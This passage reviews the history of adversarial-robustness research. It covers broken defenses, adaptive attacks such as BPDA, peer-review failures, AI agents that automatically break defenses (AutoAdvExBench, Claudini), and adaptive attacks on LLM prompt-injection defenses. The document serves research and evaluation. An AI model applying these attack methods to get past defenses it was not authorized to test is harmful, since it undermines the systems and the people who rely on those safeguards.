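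Other defenses took much less work to break. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted a defense whose authors claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation bound of ε = 0.5. At that bound an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square, so no classifier of ten digits can do better than about 10%. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) reduced the defense's accuracy to 0% by changing one line of its authors' code.

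That line had applied BPDA where it did not belong. The authors revised the defense, but their new test wrongly left BPDA out in one place, and Carlini broke the defense again by adding it there. The authors revised it once more, and Carlini broke the third version by disabling a single line. By then, defenders knew BPDA well enough to include it in their own tests, but these defenders misapplied it twice.

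Adversarial training has held up throughout these studies. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists adversarial training and certified defenses as the approaches that survive adaptive testing, and describes the limits of both. Besides the limits that Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018, adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Certified defenses based on random noise are slow, and usually guarantee safety only against changes too small for a person to notice.

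### AI agents as attackers

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents built on language models could read a defense's code and design a new attack for it. The argument that someone can always build a defense to stop a given attack does not rule out such an automated attacker, because the argument applies only to fixed attacks.

They started from more than 600,000 research papers and narrowed these to 211 diverse defenses with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, mainly because it depended on outdated software. That left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defenses that Google had rewritten as clear, simple exercises for a course. An agent succeeded if it cut a defense's accuracy to less than half its normal level. This standard is fairly demanding, and the 2018 attack on Defense-GAN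 would not have met it.

In the March 2025 version, the best model on real defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51, or 21%. The agent worked in stages, so Carlini and colleagues could see where it got stuck. It got 31 defenses running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. A single gradient step worked on 13, and a full iterative attack on 11. Where the gradients were obfuscated, the agent could take steps but made no progress, and it never found the right fix. Obfuscated gradients thus stopped the agent much as they had stopped the defenders of 2018. The models also failed to break any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version did not contain.

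The results improved quickly. In the version published at ICML that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses. Several agents together broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the course exercises. The models might have seen published breaks of some of these defenses in training, but in the March tests even giving a model the relevant attack paper had not helped much. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the 2025 figures are best read as a lower bound on what agents can do now.

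By March 2026, agents were also inventing attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents more than 30 earlier methods for attacking language models and a program that scored each new attempt. The agents' methods beat all the earlier automated ones. The researchers propose this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defense. Tramèr and colleagues were right about fixed tools such as AutoAttack, but their broader claim that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" no longer holds.

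Researchers have found the same weakness in tests of other kinds of defenses. Some privacy defenses are meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training images, and *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that simple adaptive changes let attackers recover substantially more private information from most of them. For language models, adaptive attackers have fully or substantially broken a dozen well-known defenses. The automated attack in *AutoDojo* (2026) got past four of five defenses that had almost completely stopped a fixed attack. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) expect language models to be the harder case, because researchers agree less on what counts as a successful attack on them than they do for small changes to an image.

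## Whether reviewing of defense papers changed

According to a count by Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses whose authors had tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020.

Each figure comes from a different small sample. The 2017 figure comes from a study in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. The 2018 figure covers the nine ICLR defenses, so "one third" means about three papers. The 2020 figure covers the thirteen defenses that Tramèr's group picked by hand. Carlini found no adaptive attack in three of those, so "nearly all" means ten of thirteen, or 77%. In samples this small, a single paper changes the share by about ten percentage points. Carlini also co-wrote all three studies, so much the same people judged what counts as adaptive each time. Even so, one or two misjudged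 papers could not explain a rise from almost none to ten of thirteen.

Code sharing also improved, from four of the nine ICLR defenses in 2018 to all thirteen in 2020, though the later count includes code that authors sent privately.

These figures describe what authors did and don't show what reviewers demanded. Authors may have added adaptive attacks because they expected someone to break their defense, or because reviewers had begun rejecting papers without them.

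### The written rules

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner closed their 2018 paper with three rules for evaluating a defense. The first was to state a realistic threat model, with no artificial limit on the attacker's computing power. A defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. The second rule was to make claims specific enough to test, such as 90% accuracy at ε = 0.031 in ℓ∞ against an attacker with full white-box access. The third was to try an adaptive attack, and to design a new one whenever the defense changes.

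*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) expanded this advice into a long checklist for reviewers as well as people building defenses. Its nine authors included Goodfellow and Madry, who had developed adversarial training, so the advice came from people who had built defenses and not only from those known for breaking them.

They sorted the items by how much damage a mistake does. The most serious group includes leaving out the threat model, the adaptive attack, or the accuracy on ordinary images. They included an item only if they knew of several broken evaluations that it would have exposed. Several items also match failures described earlier:

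| Check | Defense whose evaluation fell short |
|---|---|
| Do not rely on a single-step attack | Stochastic activation pruning |
| A transfer attack should do worse than a white-box attack | Thermometer encoding |
| Average over the defense's random choices | ME-Net |
| Doubling the number of steps should not help the attacker | Ensemble diversity |
| At a very large bound, accuracy should fall to guessing | The defense at IEEE S&P 2024 |

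The last three evaluations appeared in or after 2019, when the same advice was in print or about to be.

Carlini and colleagues used the list's first item to warn against following it mindlessly, and they called the items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A worthless defense could pass every check, while Madry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known, did not pass them all. The advice is sound, but it makes the list harder to use in reviewing, because a missing item usually justifies a question to the authors rather than a rejection.

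### What reviewers asked for

The reviewing records that NeurIPS published for its 2019 conference include two of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr's group later broke.

One is the detector by Hu and colleagues, which accepts an image if random noise doesn't change the classifier's label but a few gradient steps do. They expected most adversarial examples to fail at least one of these tests. They claimed that the detector caught 49% of adversarial examples on ImageNet when the attacker knew about it, while wrongly flagging 20% of ordinary images.

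In the NeurIPS reviews of *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019), Reviewer 1 objected to how Hu's group had used BPDA, pointing out that the attack's objectives could be differentiated directly, without approximation, and asking for those results. Reviewer 1 also wanted more attacks aimed at the detector, including the boundary attack, which needs only the model's final label. Reviewer 2 asked what would stop an attacker from adjusting an image repeatedly until it passed the detector. Tramèr's group later broke the defense in roughly that way.

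NeurIPS accepted the paper. In the meta-review explaining the decision, the area chair called it a good paper on an important problem and suggested discussing one more detection method, but did not mention adaptive attacks.

The other record concerns a defense by Verma and Swami. They gave each class a code of several bits and trained an ensemble of networks to predict them, so that an attacker would have to change several outputs at once to change the label. Their response to the reviewers opens with results for "more powerful attacks", which suggests that a reviewer asked for them. They used the attack that topped a public leaderboard for breaking Madry's models. On CIFAR-10 it lowered their defense's accuracy only from 57.8% to 55.1%. They listed 47.0% for Madry's own model under the standard attack.

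In the meta-review of *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (NeurIPS 2019), the area chair called the results very promising, "especially in the rebuttal for CIFAR10". But the leaderboard attack was designed to beat a different defense. Tramèr's group later cut the defense's accuracy to under 5%. They list this break as an example of attacking the whole defense and targeting its important parts, not as one that needed a different optimization method. A stronger general-purpose attack was therefore the wrong remedy, and here it made a weak defense look better.

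Some reviewers in 2019 were asking good questions, and at least one knew the 2018 techniques by name, but both papers were still accepted. Two papers are too few to show how common this was, especially since both come from a set of defenses that other researchers broke. Reviews of accepted papers also can't show how many weak defenses reviewers rejected. Without similar reviews from before 2018, we can't tell whether reviewing changed.

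### The novelty objection

Reviewers also had to judge papers that re-evaluated defenses. When Tramèr and colleagues submitted their study of thirteen defenses to NeurIPS in 2020, Reviewer 3 mainly questioned whether it contributed enough. Earlier work, including the 2018 paper and the 2019 checklist, had already shown that defenses often fail against stronger attacks and had explained how to test them. Tramèr and colleagues mostly used BPDA, EOT or better settings for standard attacks, so Reviewer 3 did not consider the technical part novel.

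Tramèr's group replied that the lack of new attacks was a strength, because inventing them would have given the false impression that defenders still lacked the tools to test their own work.

That is a good answer, and Reviewer 3 accepted that it settled the questions about related work. According to the meta-review, the first reviews of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues were mixed, and the area chair recommended acceptance after several rounds of discussion because the paper "has its value although being not perfect". The 2018 paper had a similar finding about fewer defenses, but it also introduced a new technique and won an award. This contrast fits with a preference for new methods over careful testing, though two papers at different conferences are weak evidence.

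The objection is also a sign of progress, since a reviewer could call adaptive testing old news only once it was well known. But Reviewer 2, who claimed long experience in security research, thought the study important because it showed "the low quality of adversarial ML defense publications that are accepted". Reviewer 2 also wanted a more exact threat model for each attack, since "white box" alone does not specify what information the attacker can obtain. Athalye and colleagues had made a similar complaint about such labels in 2018.

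### Weak evaluations that reviewers let through

Carlini wrote in February 2020 that the rate at which leading conferences accepted broken defenses was "getting concerning". One cause was a shortage of qualified reviewers. Each recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had received between 50 and 100 defense papers, so by chance a few would reach only reviewers who had never learned how to evaluate a defense. Researchers also had an incentive not to break their own defenses, because if they spent six months on one and then broke it, they would have a negative result that they would struggle to publish.

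Carlini's larger complaint was that reviewers seemed to want a defense that worked under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, and that good papers with narrower claims never got in. Any paper claiming such a defense was almost certainly wrong, he argued, so reviewers were in effect selecting for errors. Carlini offered no count of rejected papers, so this is one experienced researcher's impression. In a mild example from the 2019 reviews, Reviewer 1 doubted the practical significance of Hu's detector partly because its results were below those of Madry's models, but admitted that the comparison between a detector and a robust classifier wasn't exact.

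Carlini also noticed that authors now argued at length that their results did not come from making gradient descent fail, and then turned out to be wrong "in all cases". That is an overstatement, since Xiao's group masked gradients openly and the test of asymmetrical adversarial training failed because of its loss function. Still, his observation suggests that, because of the 2018 paper, authors knew they needed to address obfuscated gradients, but could do so with a few paragraphs of argument instead of a test.

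IEEE S&P, a leading security conference whose reviewers might be expected to think like attackers, also accepted defense papers with impossible results in 2023 and 2024, according to Carlini. The 2024 paper, besides its impossible accuracy on MNIST, reported 94% accuracy under attack and 83% without one, so an attacker who did nothing would have done better than the attack in that test. The 2023 paper reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though a change of 1.0 is enough to replace any image with any other.

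Reviewers could have caught these errors without running code or inventing an attack, because the errors were visible in the papers' own figures. Carlini concluded that the reviewers were either unable to do the work or too overworked to do it properly. Two papers are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that the simplest checks were still not routine after five years of written guidance.

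Correcting the 2024 paper was no easier. Carlini emailed its authors six times in six weeks for details of their latest fix, then asked the program chairs for help, without success. He received the code only after publishing his criticism.

Some of the pressure for better testing came from outside peer review. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes public leaderboards that tested every model in the same framework and excluded defenses that were hard to evaluate, such as those with random or non-differentiable parts. Such a rule keeps out most defenses with shattered or stochastic gradients, whether or not reviewers notice the problem.

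### Who gets the credit

The 2018 paper can't explain the first part of the rise in adaptive testing, because the "one third" figure describes the ICLR papers that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined, which were written before anyone could read the results. Tramèr's group attributes the later rise to "recent community efforts and guidelines" in general.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner wrote that earlier work by Carlini and Wagner and by Madry's group had already made many of the same points as their rules. They also said Madry's group had run all the tests that their own paper recommends for spotting obfuscated gradients. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues published another influential tool, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues say in their checklist that this attack has broken many defenses. The ICLR study is one of 17 papers they cite as evidence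 that defense evaluations tend to be wrong or incomplete.

Other researchers credit the 2018 paper most clearly for BPDA. The checklist cites the paper when it recommends the technique, and NeurIPS reviewers referred to BPDA in 2019 and 2020.

In their second ICML talk, Athalye and colleagues recommended several checks that reappear in the 2019 evaluation checklist, such as comparing iterative attacks with single-step ones. Carlini says the checklist grew partly out of advice published online in 2018. But Carlini and Athalye were the checklist's first two authors, so the overlap is better evidence that they developed their own advice than that others adopted it.

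Later researchers often credit several studies together. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs*, for example, cites Uesato et al., Athalye et al. and Tramèr et al. jointly for breaking more than 50 defenses published at leading conferences. Nobody has separated the effect of the 2018 paper from that of the other studies, and doing so may be impossible because many of the same people worked on them.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

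Adaptive testing did not carry over well to language models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that many academic evaluations of defenses still used attacks that were not adapted to the defense, and cites the 2019 checklist on why that is a problem. (In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email.) *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes the testing of language-model defenses as strictly worse than the testing of image defenses a decade earlier. Neither paper gives a count comparable to the one for 2017 to 2020, so these are informed judgments.

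Even when researchers run adaptive tests, the results can be hard to interpret. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a defense that works outside the language model, and labels its results preliminary. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterward. By the 2019 checklist, an adaptive attack that does worse than a fixed one is a sign that the attack needs more work. The defense may still be strong, and the sample is very small (n = 3).

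Outside testing may also become rarer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* predicts that many researchers will lack the resources or incentive to test other people's language-model defenses, so another long series of independent breaks is unlikely.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that better reviewing before publication is not a realistic solution. Reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, while finding and proving a deep flaw usually takes much longer. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, up about tenfold in less than a decade. The large conferences also have no standard way to attach a correction to a published paper. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore propose a separate, prestigious track for papers that challenge earlier research, and cite the 2018 paper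 as an example. NeurIPS published the proposal in its track for position papers. They admit that much of their evidence is anecdotal. The 2018 paper is also an awkward example, since it did very well without a special track, but the mixed first reviews of the 2020 study support their case.

NeurIPS has since made some progress on this. For 2026 it introduced contribution types that formally recognize negative results, according to Voss's *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (2026). Reviewers are supposed to judge a paper's novelty by the standard of its type, which could help with the objection Tramèr's group faced. NeurIPS also made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) an official track, with 16 accepted papers and a full day of sessions scheduled for 10 December 2026.

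Schaeffer's group rejected "Reproducibility" as a name for their track because a reproducible result can still support a misleading conclusion. For example, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the reported accuracy of the thermometer encoding defense before they broke it.
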